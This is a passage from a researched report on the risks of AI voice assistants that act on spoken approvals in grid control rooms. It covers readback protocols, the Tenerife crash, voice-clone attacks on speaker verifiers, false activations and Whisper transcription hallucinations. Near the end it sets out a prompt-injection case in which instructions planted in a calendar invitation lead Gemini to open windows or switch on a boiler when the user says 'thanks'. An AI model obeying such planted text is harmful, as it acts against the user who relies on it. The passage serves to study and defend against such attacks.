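The premises that held in this case can fail in others. A system might propose opening breaker 12 but open breaker 21 because the language model swapped the digits in its tool call. Or a repair crew might report a change on the neighbouring line while the operator takes two minutes to think. Her "yes" would then approve an action that was safe when the assistant asked but may no longer be.

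The inference needs every premise to hold, so small doubts add up. If each premise held in 99 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in 0.99⁶ of them, or about 94 per cent. Roughly one approval in 17 would then rest on something false. The premises are not independent, as the phone call shows, and nobody has measured these rates for a control room. But the calculation shows why a very accurate speech recogniser does not make a spoken approval reliable, since it makes only some of the premises more likely to hold.

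A person can satisfy all six premises and still approve something harmful, for instance if intruders have falsified her screen, as in the 2026 attacks. One might object that the list is therefore too short, but she has still authorised the action. She lacks good information, and better evidence of her approval would not supply it.

### Operating Instructions on the grid

Grid operators give many orders by telephone, often to people in other companies. On the North American grid, NERC's standard COM-002-4, *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, sets the rules for these calls. FERC (2015), the US federal energy regulator, approved the standard in an order that traces the rules partly to the blackout of August 2003, after which a US-Canadian task force recommended tighter communication protocols, especially for emergencies.

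The standard applies to Operating Instructions, which are commands, from staff who run the grid in real time, to change or preserve the state, status, output or input of grid equipment. An order to leave breaker 12 closed counts because it preserves the breaker's state. A discussion of general information or possible options does not count. The Alberta version, AESO's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (2024), says that such a discussion "is not a command".

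The exclusion matters because an instruction can oblige the person who receives it to act. Another NERC standard, IRO-001-4, requires grid companies to comply with instructions from their reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid. The companies may refuse only if the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. If discussing options counted as giving an instruction, a coordinator who mentioned opening a line as a possibility could cause a company to open it.

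By this definition, the assistant raises an option when it says, "Line 4 is overloaded. Shall I open breaker 12?" An operator who replies "yes, we could do that" is still discussing the option, even though her reply begins with the word the software is set to detect.

Once someone does give a command by voice to one other person, the standard requires what the industry calls three-part communication:

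1. The issuer gives the instruction, for example "Open breaker 12 on line 4."
2. The receiver repeats it, though not necessarily word for word, or asks to hear it again.
3. The issuer confirms the repetition if it is correct. If it is wrong, she gives the instruction again. If the receiver does not respond or has not understood, she takes some other action.

The middle step, the readback, is strong evidence on Clark and Schaefer's scale, and the issuer hears it before the receiver touches the equipment. Other rules in the standard make the readback more useful. Companies must specify what to call the equipment where their networks meet, so that two people do not use one name for different breakers. They must also specify when an instruction needs a clock time. New operators train in the protocol before they issue or receive their first instruction, and the companies that issue instructions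 review their operators' performance at least once a year.

The assistant's exchange with the operator resembles the end of such a call, since one side names an action and the other confirms it, but the opening order is missing. In three-part communication, the person with authority gives the order first, and her closing "correct" refers back to it. Here the software named the action and the operator only said yes. She could supply the missing evidence of her intent by saying "open breaker 12" herself, since she is much less likely to say that by accident in a phone call about something else.

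The readback rule in COM-002-4 covers oral instructions that are "two-party, person-to-person". If control rooms adopt the assistants that Chatterjee proposes, that wording would not cover an operator's order to the software, so a utility could not rely on the standard to require a readback.

### The industry's objection

NERC's *Consideration of Comments*, published in November 2012, answers 80 sets of comments from about 141 companies on an early draft of the rule. About half of the commenters disagreed with the proposed definition of an Operating Instruction. They feared, among other things, that it would cover ordinary discussion of how to solve a problem. In response, the drafters added the exclusion for discussions of information and options.

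Commenters had a more basic objection, that routine switching did not need readback, and they wanted to limit it to emergency orders. They argued that the number of routine instructions would overwhelm anyone who had to monitor them and keep the evidence. They also argued that operators might concentrate on following the protocol when they should be dealing with the fault, which would make the grid less reliable.

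The drafters replied that any Operating Instruction can put the grid at risk, not just one given in an emergency. This seems right, since the person giving a routine order may not know that it is about to cause an emergency. But the drafters conceded much of the point about enforcement. Under the final standard, operators should use three-part communication at all times, but NERC treats a single failure as a violation only in an emergency. In normal operation, auditors look at whether the company trained its staff, assessed them and corrected their mistakes.

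The drafters also lost or gave up some details. They had defended a rule that operators use agreed code words for letters and numbers that sound alike. Many commenters said the rule would only cause confusion and delay, and COM-002-4 does not include it.

COM-002-4 was still current in autumn 2026. NBEUB's *Reliability Standards*, a list from New Brunswick's energy regulator, shows no other version of COM-002. The list includes approved replacements for other standards, some taking effect as late as October 2029, so an approved successor to COM-002-4 would probably appear there.

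The practice may soon spread to data centres, including those that train and run AI. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes a draft standard, CLO-002, that draws on COM-002. Companies that operate large data centres would have to train staff to handle spoken person-to-person instructions from grid operators, and the data centres' owners would have to comply with those instructions. Comments and the first ballot close on 18 September 2026 (Mali, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*). FERC has ordered NERC to file its standards for these loads by the end of December.

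### The "OK" at Tenerife

Aviation also relies on readback, and its deadliest accident happened just after a correct readback. A pilot needs two permissions to leave. The route clearance describes where to fly after take-off, and the take-off clearance allows the plane to start down the runway.

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, and low cloud hid both from the controllers. The KLM plane was at one end, ready to take off, and the Pan Am plane was taxiing towards it. According to the transcript in the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the KLM co-pilot asked for the route clearance. The controller gave it, including a right turn "after takeoff". The co-pilot read the route back and added that they were "now at takeoff", and while he was still talking, the captain released the brakes.

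The controller, who had not given a take-off clearance, took this to mean that the plane was in position and waiting. He answered "Okay", and about two seconds later told the KLM crew to stand by for take-off until he called. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway. The overlapping transmissions caused a loud whistle in the KLM cockpit, which made both messages hard to hear. The planes collided less than half a minute later, and 583 people died.

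Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation found in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) that the controller's "OK" to the KLM crew was incorrect but "irrelevant in this case", because the take-off had begun about six and a half seconds earlier. The report gives the captain's take-off without clearance as the fundamental cause. Some accounts instead blame the "OK". In *Learning from the Tenerife Disaster*, a training video from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, the crew hears only "OK", and the captain then sets the engines to full power.

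The exchange is still a good example of a "yes" that could mean two things. The controller said "OK" to a plane he thought was waiting in position, but it had already begun its take-off. His mistake was easy to make. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood that the crew was announcing a take-off.

The captain behaved as if a message about where to fly after take-off also allowed him to take off. The co-pilot's readback of the route could not correct this, because the route was right and the mistake was about the kind of permission given.

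The crew had one more chance to stop as the plane gathered speed, when the KLM flight engineer asked, in the English transcript, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain replied with an emphatic "Oh, yes". In answer to this negative question, his "yes" meant that the runway was clear, which was false. The crew evidently understood him, since neither the engineer nor the co-pilot objected again. The investigators thought the captain's prestige might have made it hard for them to imagine him making such a large error.

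The Spanish board recommended standard, unequivocal language. It wanted controllers to avoid "take-off" in route clearances and to leave enough time between a route clearance and a take-off clearance. Aviation adopted the restriction on the word, and SKYbrary's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide* now tells controllers to use "take-off" only when issuing a clearance to take off. It rules out phrases such as "after take-off", while "after departure" does not clear anyone to go. An instruction to hold needs a full readback. The British radio manual, as pilots quote it in the forum thread *Confusion take off talk*, also requires controllers to issue a take-off clearance separately from any other clearance.

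Reserving a word this way addresses the problem that readback missed. If "take-off" occurs only in the message that permits it, a crew that has not heard the word has no permission. A control room could do the same with a phrase that operators use only to authorise an action. "Yes" would be a poor choice because people say it so often in ordinary conversation.

### Software that checks the readback

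Readback works only if the operator who gave the instruction listens to it. A tired operator who expects to hear "breaker 12" may hear it even when the field worker says "breaker 20". Utilities make thousands of these calls a year, and one wrong switch number can kill someone working on a line.

EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, has tried using AI to catch miscommunications in calls between operators and field operators. It worked with a large utility and Datch, a company that makes a voice interface for industrial workers. The DISTRIBUTECH conference abstract *How a utility can use AI to identify operator-to-field-operator miscommunications* describes the method. One model picks out the calls that contain switching orders. The system transcribes each call and separates the two speakers. It then uses language models, along with software that picks out the names of things such as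 switches and lines, to find where the speakers' words do not match. It is meant to alert both speakers.

The partners tested the idea on recorded calls and describe the demonstration as successful so far, but they give no detection or error rates. They were still working to make the alarms less sensitive and sort them by severity, which suggests the system raised too many alarms.

False alarms matter because mismatches are presumably rare. Suppose a utility makes 5,000 switching calls a year and 25 of them contain a mismatch. A system that catches all 25 but raises an alarm on 5 per cent of correct calls would produce about 249 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

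Comparing words is also not enough to check a readback, because COM-002-4 lets the receiver paraphrase. "Opening number 12 now" may be a correct readback of "Open breaker 12 on line 4", while "open breaker 12 on line 5" shares nearly every word with the order and is wrong. Local jargon makes this harder. EPRI found that an earlier trial of Datch's assistant with job planners at Con Edison was too short for the system to learn the planners' slang and shorthand for equipment.

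Even so, this is a relatively safe use of AI in a control room. The software listens to two people and cannot operate a breaker. If it misses a mismatch, they are roughly where they would have been without it, provided they have not started to rely on it.

### What a readback can and cannot catch

A readback is good at catching errors in how the receiver heard or understood an order. It exposes a misheard number, and if no readback comes, the issuer knows that the order may not have arrived. Hearing her order repeated also gives her a chance to notice that she named the wrong breaker. An assistant offers the same protection if it repeats a spoken order before acting, but the coating machine that Hofmann and colleagues built does not do this.

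The protection is weaker if the receiver uses the readback to guess. *Standard Phraseology* describes a case in which a driver misinterpreted an ambiguous instruction from the tower and drove onto a runway where a light aircraft was waiting to depart. The controller could see the vehicle and withheld take-off clearance. The investigators warned against reading back a guess at a doubtful clearance and relying on the controller's response to settle it. A busy controller may miss the error, and the guess then looks like an agreed instruction, so a receiver in doubt should ask. The same applies to a language model, which can turn an unclear order into a fluent, specific readback with no sign that it was guessing.

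The issuer's closing confirmation is usually just "correct" or "yes". One could ask for evidence that she meant it, and then for evidence of that evidence. Clark and Schaefer observed that people end this regress by accepting weaker evidence at each step. This works well enough between two people on a telephone line, because each knows the other is taking part in the call. An assistant listening through a microphone in a busy room has no such assurance. If it repeats an order and waits for "yes", a word meant for someone else can complete the exchange.

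A perfect readback does not catch every error. If the operator has misread her diagram and orders the wrong breaker opened, the field worker will repeat the wrong number and she will confirm it. Her confirmation also does not cover anything that changes on the line afterwards. A readback does not establish who is giving the order, either. An impostor who phones a substation can follow every step of three-part communication by issuing an instruction, listening to the repetition and confirming it.

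## Why a voice does not prove who is speaking

A voice assistant can mistake an impostor for the operator, just as a person on the telephone can. When it does, the first premise behind a spoken approval is false, because the speaker was not authorised. The usual technical remedy is speaker verification, in which software compares a voice with a stored profile to decide whether both belong to the same person. It works fairly well on people who are not trying to deceive it, but much less well on cloned voices.

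### From a voice to a score

Verification begins with enrolment, when the operator records samples of her speech. A neural network converts each sample into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects how she sounds more than what she says. The system averages these embeddings and stores the result as her voiceprint. When someone speaks later, the same network produces an embedding of the new recording, and the system calculates a score for how similar it is to the voiceprint. The system accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold (*CBW*, 2025).

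Many systems, including the one in *ReDimNet2+* (2026), use cosine similarity as the score. If e is the new embedding and v is the profile, the score is (e · v) / (‖e‖ ‖v‖), which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The score is 1 when the directions are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

*HyVox* (2026) describes a speaker-recognition system small enough for a low-power device. A person enrols with 60 seconds of speech, which the system cuts into 29 overlapping three-second windows and averages into a profile of 32 numbers. A single window gives a noisy estimate of who is talking, so the system averages three before deciding, and its first decision takes nine seconds. It picks the enrolled speaker with the best score, or returns "unknown" if that score is below the threshold.

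### Two kinds of error

The false match rate is the share of comparisons with other people's voices in which the system wrongly accepts the speaker. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons with the right person's voice in which the system wrongly rejects the speaker.

The threshold determines the balance between false matches and false non-matches. Suppose the operator usually scores about 0.75 against her own profile but only 0.62 when she has a cold, and a colleague with a similar voice scores 0.58. A threshold of 0.55 admits both of them. A threshold of 0.70 keeps out the colleague, but also the operator whenever she has a cold. A threshold of 0.60 separates these two people, but across thousands of speakers the scores overlap, so raising the threshold to reduce false matches adds false non-matches.

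Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. It is convenient for comparing systems, but that threshold would allow far too many false matches for a control room. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its 2025 guidelines on digital identity, requires biometric systems to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. It also recommends a false non-match rate below 5 per cent.

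Suppose a control-room assistant makes one false match in 10,000 comparisons and picks up 2,000 utterances a day from people without authority, such as visitors, trainees and contractors. If it compares each utterance with a single operator's profile, it will accept about one every five days. If it looks for the best match among ten enrolled operators, each utterance has ten chances to match, and the expected number rises to about two a day. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the speaker would not be saying anything that sounded like an approval. At a false non-match rate of 5 per cent, an operator who gives 40 spoken approvals in a shift would also have to repeat about two of them.

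A one-word answer makes both errors more likely. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how little short speech reveals about the speaker. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), the equal error rate of a widely used type of verifier rose from 2.4 per cent on three-second clips to 18.4 per cent on one-second clips. Retraining on short clips reduced the one-second rate to 10.3 per cent, and a method that compensates for the missing detail from an archive of voice features reduced it to 8.3 per cent.

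Even at 8.3 per cent, the 2,000 utterances would produce about 167 false matches a day. A utility could tighten the threshold, but the system would then reject the operator's own "yes" more than one time in twelve. Having her say "open breaker 12 on line 4" would work better because it gives the verifier more speech to analyse.

### What a clone does to the error rate

NIST sets its limit of one in 10,000 for zero-effort impostors, people who present their own characteristics without trying to imitate anyone. For a voice system, such a rate measures how often the software accepts one person's voice as another's. A recording of the operator is her own voice, so a good verifier ought to give it a high score. A clone is synthetic speech generated to resemble her voice, and the score measures that resemblance. A utility therefore cannot use the rate to estimate how often the system would accept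 a recording or a clone.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, used three freely available programs to clone the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women, from 20 minutes of speech each. They then played the clones to a voice verifier with its threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000. The verifier accepted 43 per cent of the clones from one program, 56 per cent from another and 83 per cent from the third.

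A threshold strict enough to exclude most clones would also exclude the operator much of the time. The clones had average similarity scores between 0.56 and 0.68, while two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Limiting repeated attempts would also do little to help. NIST allows a biometric system without forgery detection at most five failures in a row before it must impose a delay. If attempts succeeded independently, at least one of five tries with the least successful of the three programs would get through 94 per cent of the time.

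The verifier accepts a random stranger 0.01 per cent of the time and a voice from the most successful cloning program 83 per cent of the time. Suppose it accepts the real operator 95 per cent of the time. A match is then 9,500 times as likely if the operator is speaking as it would be if a random stranger were (0.95 ÷ 0.0001), but only about 1.14 times as likely as it would be with the cloned voice (0.95 ÷ 0.83). A match is therefore strong evidence that the speaker is not a random stranger, but hardly any evidence that the voice is not a clone.

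The exact percentages would differ in other settings. Hong and colleagues present their findings as a weakness of commercial systems, but they tested a standard research verifier that they had trained themselves, and a bank's product might do better or worse. An attacker might also have less than 20 minutes of speech to work with, though this gives little protection to people who spend their shifts on recorded telephone lines. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) notes that some current methods need only a few seconds of speech.

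### What people can hear

Cloning a voice is also cheap. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the political consultant Steven Kramer was behind the calls and that a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offers cloning for as little as $5 a month. Kramer was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls was fined $1 million.

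Unlike someone listening to a recorded call, a field worker who receives a switching order can question the speaker, but may see no reason to if the voice sounds right. Barrington and colleagues tested ElevenLabs voice clones of 220 speakers on 604 listeners. About half the listeners judged whether pairs of clips were of the same person, without knowing that some clips were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners typically judged them to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median was only 11 per cent, so the listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

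The other listeners heard single clips and knew that some were AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They did somewhat better with longer clips and unscripted speech, but switching orders are short and scripted. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions when a caller's identity is in doubt.

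Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell cloned voices from real ones. In their final experiment, 50 listeners judged 40 real voices, 40 clones of those voices and 40 AI voices not modelled on any particular person. The listeners called the clones human 70 per cent of the time and the real voices 72 per cent. Their average sensitivity was 0.13, where 0 means no ability to distinguish the two. They were much better at spotting the AI voices not modelled on a particular person, which they called human only 39 per cent of the time.

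The listeners had disadvantages that a field worker might not have. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every clip, which may have taken away useful clues. The listeners in both studies were judging strangers, and someone who has spoken to the same operator every week for years may notice more. But the listeners were concentrating on the voice, while a field worker during a fault is concentrating on the equipment.

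### NIST's exclusion of voice

NIST allows a system to use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, something the person holds. A fingerprint may unlock a security key, for example, but may not replace it. NIST says that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used", which excludes voice even in combination with a key.

The ban is in the rules on presentation attacks, which are attempts to fool a sensor with an imitation. NIST instead requires systems that use faces to detect such attacks, and recommends detection for fingerprints and irises. It evidently did not consider detection good enough to allow voice on the same terms.

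NIST wrote the guidelines for people who log in to US government systems, so they do not bind a private utility. Still, a utility that relied on a voice match to open a breaker would be accepting evidence that NIST rejects for logging in to an online account. An operator also reveals her voice in every call, and the utility cannot issue her a new one after somebody copies it.

### The case for keeping voice

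Supporters of voice verification reasonably reply to the cloning results that no one should run a verifier without a clone detector. Detectors look for traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. The main public test of them is ASVspoof, a series of challenges that began in 2015. The fifth and latest edition drew 53 teams and used speech from almost 2,000 volunteers. Its evaluation included 16 kinds of attack absent from the training data, seven of them designed to mislead a detector, a speaker verifier or both.

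Wang and colleagues retested four of the best systems from the part of the challenge that allowed outside training data. On a sample of the challenge's own recordings, the systems' equal error rates were between 3.3 and 4.3 per cent. On five other collections of real and fake speech, the rates were above 10 per cent in 19 of the 20 tests, and the highest was 26.6 per cent.

Detectors have improved since then. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about the company's own detector, reports an equal error rate of 0.14 per cent on ASVspoof 5. The detector caught at least 99.9 per cent of the examples in 15 of the 16 kinds of attack. The recordings included compressed audio and audio sent through real telephones and Bluetooth devices. In a control room with 200 genuine spoken orders a day, that error rate would mean roughly two false alarms a week, which operators could tolerate.

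A voice-clone detector that does this well in testing is worth installing, but the test covers a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one. When Hong and colleagues tested a detector on the cloning programs it had trained on, its equal error rate was 0.83 per cent. On speech from eight unfamiliar systems, the rate was 24.84 per cent. The second test used only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

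Some attacks are also much harder to detect than the average error rate suggests. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a system that checks the speaker and looks for forgery at the same time. Its detection error on ASVspoof 5 was 3.60 per cent overall, but ranged from 0.48 per cent for the attack that was easiest to detect to 7.74 per cent for the hardest. An attacker who can try several programs will settle on the one that works, so a utility should plan for the attack that is hardest to detect.

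Compression can also make genuine speech seem synthetic to a detector. Neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress and rebuild speech, leave traces similar to those of synthesis. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), one detector's equal error rate rose from 1.01 per cent on original audio to an average of 51.2 per cent after compression, which is no better than chance. If a utility's telephone provider switched to such a codec, a detector like that could start rejecting genuine operators even without an attack.

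Even a detector that separates real from fake speech well needs a suitable threshold, and the utility has to choose it before seeing the attack. One of the best systems in the challenge was so poorly calibrated that, at the preset threshold, it did no better than accepting or rejecting every recording. Wang and colleagues largely corrected this with a simple mathematical rescaling of its scores, but a utility that looked only at the equal error rate would not know the correction was needed.

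A liveness check is meant to show that a person is speaking now, for instance by asking her to repeat four random digits. This defeats an old recording, which will not contain the right sequence, but it is much weaker against a clone, because a text-to-speech program can say any digits its user types. The utility needs both a liveness check and a detector for synthetic speech. ASVspoof 5 counts only synthesised or converted speech as fake, so a low error rate there does not show that a detector would detect a replayed recording of the operator's real voice.

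Voice can also be defended as one signal among several. *Inquesto Score* (2026), a reliability test for AI agents that handle telephone calls, uses it this way. A tool scores the caller's first utterance against the account holder's voice, with a threshold of 0.68, and the agent has to use the result properly. The test is meant to examine the agent's behaviour and not the verifier's accuracy, so it uses a threshold chosen to accept the account holder in every test condition and reject every impostor. A utility would have to choose its threshold without knowing in advance which callers are impostors.

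A combination can still be useful if the voice score can only add requirements. After a poor match or an alarm from the clone detector, the system could hold the order and ask for more evidence. A good match should not excuse the operator from any requirement, because it does little to rule out a clone. The verifier would then catch some careless impostors, and its failures would leave the utility no worse off than having no verifier, except for the delay when it wrongly flags an operator.

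The need for hands-free work is the most practical argument for identifying people by voice, but it only justifies letting them give orders by voice. A technician in insulating gloves cannot easily type a PIN, and an operator handling several alarms may not want to reach for another device. The technician could still speak the order and use a badge or key to prove their identity. Places where people work with their hands are also often noisy. Moderately loud background noise raised the error rate of the detector that Hong and colleagues tested from 0.83 per cent to 16.24 per cent, although training it on noisy speech brought the rate down to 2.55 per cent.

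### A perfect match

Even a verifier that never accepted a stranger, a recording or a clone would establish only who spoke, and NIST treats the speaker's intent as a separate matter. An authentication process shows intent only if the person has to respond explicitly to each request, and presenting a biometric does not always count as such a response. For example, a phone camera may capture its owner's face while she is using the phone for something else. In such cases NIST requires an explicit act, such as pressing a button.

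A control-room microphone has the same limitation as the camera. The system in *HyVox* can identify a speaker every three seconds for as long as she talks, whether she is talking to the software or to somebody else. In the breaker 12 case, a perfect verifier would have confirmed the operator's identity, and the breaker would still have opened.

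## How a system acts on a yes that was not meant for it

A voice assistant can act on an approval the operator never gave, even when the right operator is at the microphone. Researchers have measured errors in listening and transcription fairly well, but the evidence on errors in interpreting what a speaker meant consists mostly of demonstrations.

### A microphone that opens by mistake

Home assistants usually wait for a wake word, such as "Alexa", before they process speech. A false activation occurs when the device mistakes another sound for that word. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television shows to seven smart speakers and excluded every case in which a character had said the wake word. Apple's speaker, for example, responded to "I'm sorry". The devices that activated most did so about 0.4 times an hour on average, and one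 reached 0.95 an hour during *The West Wing*.

When the researchers replayed the same audio up to 12 times, most of these mistaken activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs. A phrase that does nothing in an acceptance test may therefore wake the device later. Non-speech sounds can also wake a device. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) reports two rare cases from television soundtracks, in which a ringing phone woke a device listening for "Amazon" and a car horn woke one listening for "Alexa".

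Thubron reports in *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit* that Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a class action over recordings its assistant had made after activating without a wake word. Apple had agreed to pay $95 million in a similar case over Siri a year earlier. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Google's settlement was still awaiting approval in late August, when Weaver (2026) reported on the deadline for claims in *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here*. The allegations against Google go back to 2016, so the case provides little evidence of how often current devices activate by mistake.

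There is better evidence on whether a current system can notice the mistake afterwards. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a study from Samsung, examined 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant, 1,309 of them unintentional. A false activation can produce a clean transcript that looks like a valid command, so the text alone may not reveal the mistake. A language model, Qwen3-14B, judged each activation from the transcript, features of the sound and the state of the device. The system blocked an activation only when the model was at least 90 per cent confident that it was unintentional. At that setting, 75 per cent of the unintentional activations got through. Adding a memory of patterns from earlier mistakes reduced this to 59 per cent.

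Lowering the required confidence to 85 per cent helped the basic model, which then let through 45 per cent. But the model also blocked 21 per cent of genuine requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. An operator whose assistant ignores one in five requests would probably stop using it or ask someone to loosen the setting.

The memory learns from what users do after a mistake, such as saying "stop" or ignoring the reply. This works when a smart speaker plays the wrong song, but in a substation the breaker would already be open by the time anyone reacted.

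### Speech meant for someone else

A wake word would not have helped the operator in the breaker 12 case. The assistant had just asked a question and was listening for the answer, so it could have taken any speech in the room as a reply. A system that listens without requiring a wake word needs another way to tell whether people are talking to it or to each other.

Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, built a filter for this purpose at the company Attention Labs and tested it on 60 hours of recordings from homes and offices. With a television on, the rate of false triggers rose from 2.1 to 7.8 per cent. A stricter threshold lowered the rate to 3.4 per cent, but the share of genuine requests that the filter missed rose by six percentage points. The company produced these results itself, using its own recordings.

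Using sound alone, the filter mistook 3.8 per cent of speech between people for speech addressed to the device. If control-room staff exchanged 2,000 remarks a day, 76 would reach the assistant at that rate. Most would be harmless, because the assistant would have no question pending or the remark would not sound like an answer.

Kim and colleagues argue that some utterances cannot be sorted by their sound and wording alone. "Do it again" could be addressed to a colleague or a machine, and only the recent conversation shows which. When they removed the part of the filter that tracks this history, its F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.57. The F1 score reflects both missed requests and false triggers, and a perfect system scores 1. The test set deliberately included many ambiguous utterances, so the history might matter less in ordinary use. It would still matter a great deal for "yes", which is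 highly ambiguous without context.

The conversation history can also cause the filter to make mistakes. In one known failure, a user speaks to the device, then turns to another person and says "do it again", which the filter may treat as a continuation of the first remark. The breaker 12 operator was in nearly the same position, because the assistant had just spoken to her and an answer was due. Adding a camera that follows people's gaze raised the F1 score from 0.86 to 0.95, but this may not help when an operator is on the phone, since she may well be looking at the screen that displays the assistant's question.

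The tests by Kim and colleagues covered up to four people in a room and no industrial settings. In preliminary trials with five people, the score fell below 0.75. Other researchers have shown that attackers can hide commands in sound or light that a microphone picks up without anyone in the room noticing.

### Words nobody said

A speech recogniser can produce an approval that no one spoke. Whisper, the recogniser in the coating machine that Hofmann and colleagues built, contains a language model that generates likely text to fit the sound. It often generates text even when the sound contains no speech.

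Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper 301,317 recordings without speech, including machine sounds, animals, white noise and silence. It produced words for 40.3 per cent of them. Some of the most common phrases, such as "thanks for watching", evidently come from video subtitles in its training data. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of the invented text, so roughly one recording in ten produced it. "Okay" made up 0.94 per cent of the invented text, or one in 264 of all recordings.

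One in 264 is too often for an assistant that accepts "okay" as approval. Suppose it asks 50 questions a day and, after each, passes a stretch of background noise to the recogniser before the operator replies. If the room resembled the test recordings, the assistant would receive an "okay" that nobody said about every five days. Long pauses within speech are also a risk, and an operator who thinks before answering can leave one. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts contained unsupported text, with higher rates in recordings with long pauses.

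The problem remained in September 2026, when Zolkepli tested the same version of Whisper, large-v3, for *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Whisper produced words for 62 per cent of 42 clips of room noise and 97 per cent of 600 clips of music. More accurate recognisers exist, but people still download this one about 4.6 million times a month.

Much of this can be fixed, most simply with a detector that passes on only audio that contains a voice. In tests by Barański and colleagues, who added noise before and after real speech, a good detector cut the share of transcripts with detectable inventions from about 21 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Other researchers have changed the recogniser itself. Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted its internal signals and reduced the rate of invented text on recordings without speech from 86.9 to 27.3 per cent (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation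 via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). Zolkepli retrained it and reduced the rate on room noise to 2.4 per cent, or one of 42 clips. The retrained model still wrote words for 48 per cent of a set of real recordings chosen largely because they had fooled a recogniser.

A speech recogniser that rarely mistakes noise for words may also miss real speech, which in a control room could include an order to stop. One version of Whisper that other developers had trained to ignore noise wrote words for only 17 per cent of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41 per cent of spoken phrases, against 70 per cent for the original.

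Recognisers also mishear real speech. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper got 3.5 per cent of words wrong on clear recordings of people reading English aloud. If errors were independent, about one in five orders as long as "open breaker 12 on line 4" would contain a mistake, though the true share would be lower because errors cluster in difficult recordings. The error rate was 31.8 per cent on everyday Malaysian speech without added noise and 34.5 per cent on speech mixed with noise, so noise was probably not the main cause of the errors in the noisy speech. A utility should therefore test a recogniser on its own operators, with their accents and equipment names.

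### An answer to the wrong question

The breaker 12 assistant transcribed the operator's "yes" correctly but matched it to the wrong question. TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* describes a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant, patched in November 2025, that let a user's "yes" count as approval of a request the user had not understood.

No one seems to have published a rate for this failure. It is hard to measure because a recording shows a normal exchange, in which the assistant asks, someone says "yes" and the action follows. To find the errors, researchers would have to ask each speaker soon afterwards what they had been answering.

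### "Thanks" as a go-ahead

In early 2025, a user could unknowingly activate a household device by thanking an AI assistant for reading out their appointments. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested versions of Gemini that could read a user's calendar and operate devices in the home. They sent the user a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions to the assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title and listed the events as usual. The user then replied with an ordinary "thanks" or "sure", and Gemini treated the reply as the trigger to switch on a boiler or open a window.

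Google had tried to keep the parts of the assistant separate. Only a coordinating model could start the agent that ran the house; the agent that read the calendar could not. But the calendar agent passed its findings to the coordinating model as text, including the planted instructions. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and here the user's polite words triggered it.

The researchers used only their own accounts. They assessed 14 scenarios across Gemini's web and mobile versions and Google Assistant, rated the risk of each, and then estimated the risk that would remain with a set of defences in place.

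| Scenario | Risk as found | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a window; streaming video of the user; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings; phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Switching on a boiler; switching lights; locating the user; abusive messages | High | Low |
| Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
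| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 per cent of threats were rated high to critical, although ten of 14 is 71 per cent. They did not run a new demonstration of every scenario. For disinformation they relied on another researcher's earlier attack, and they describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

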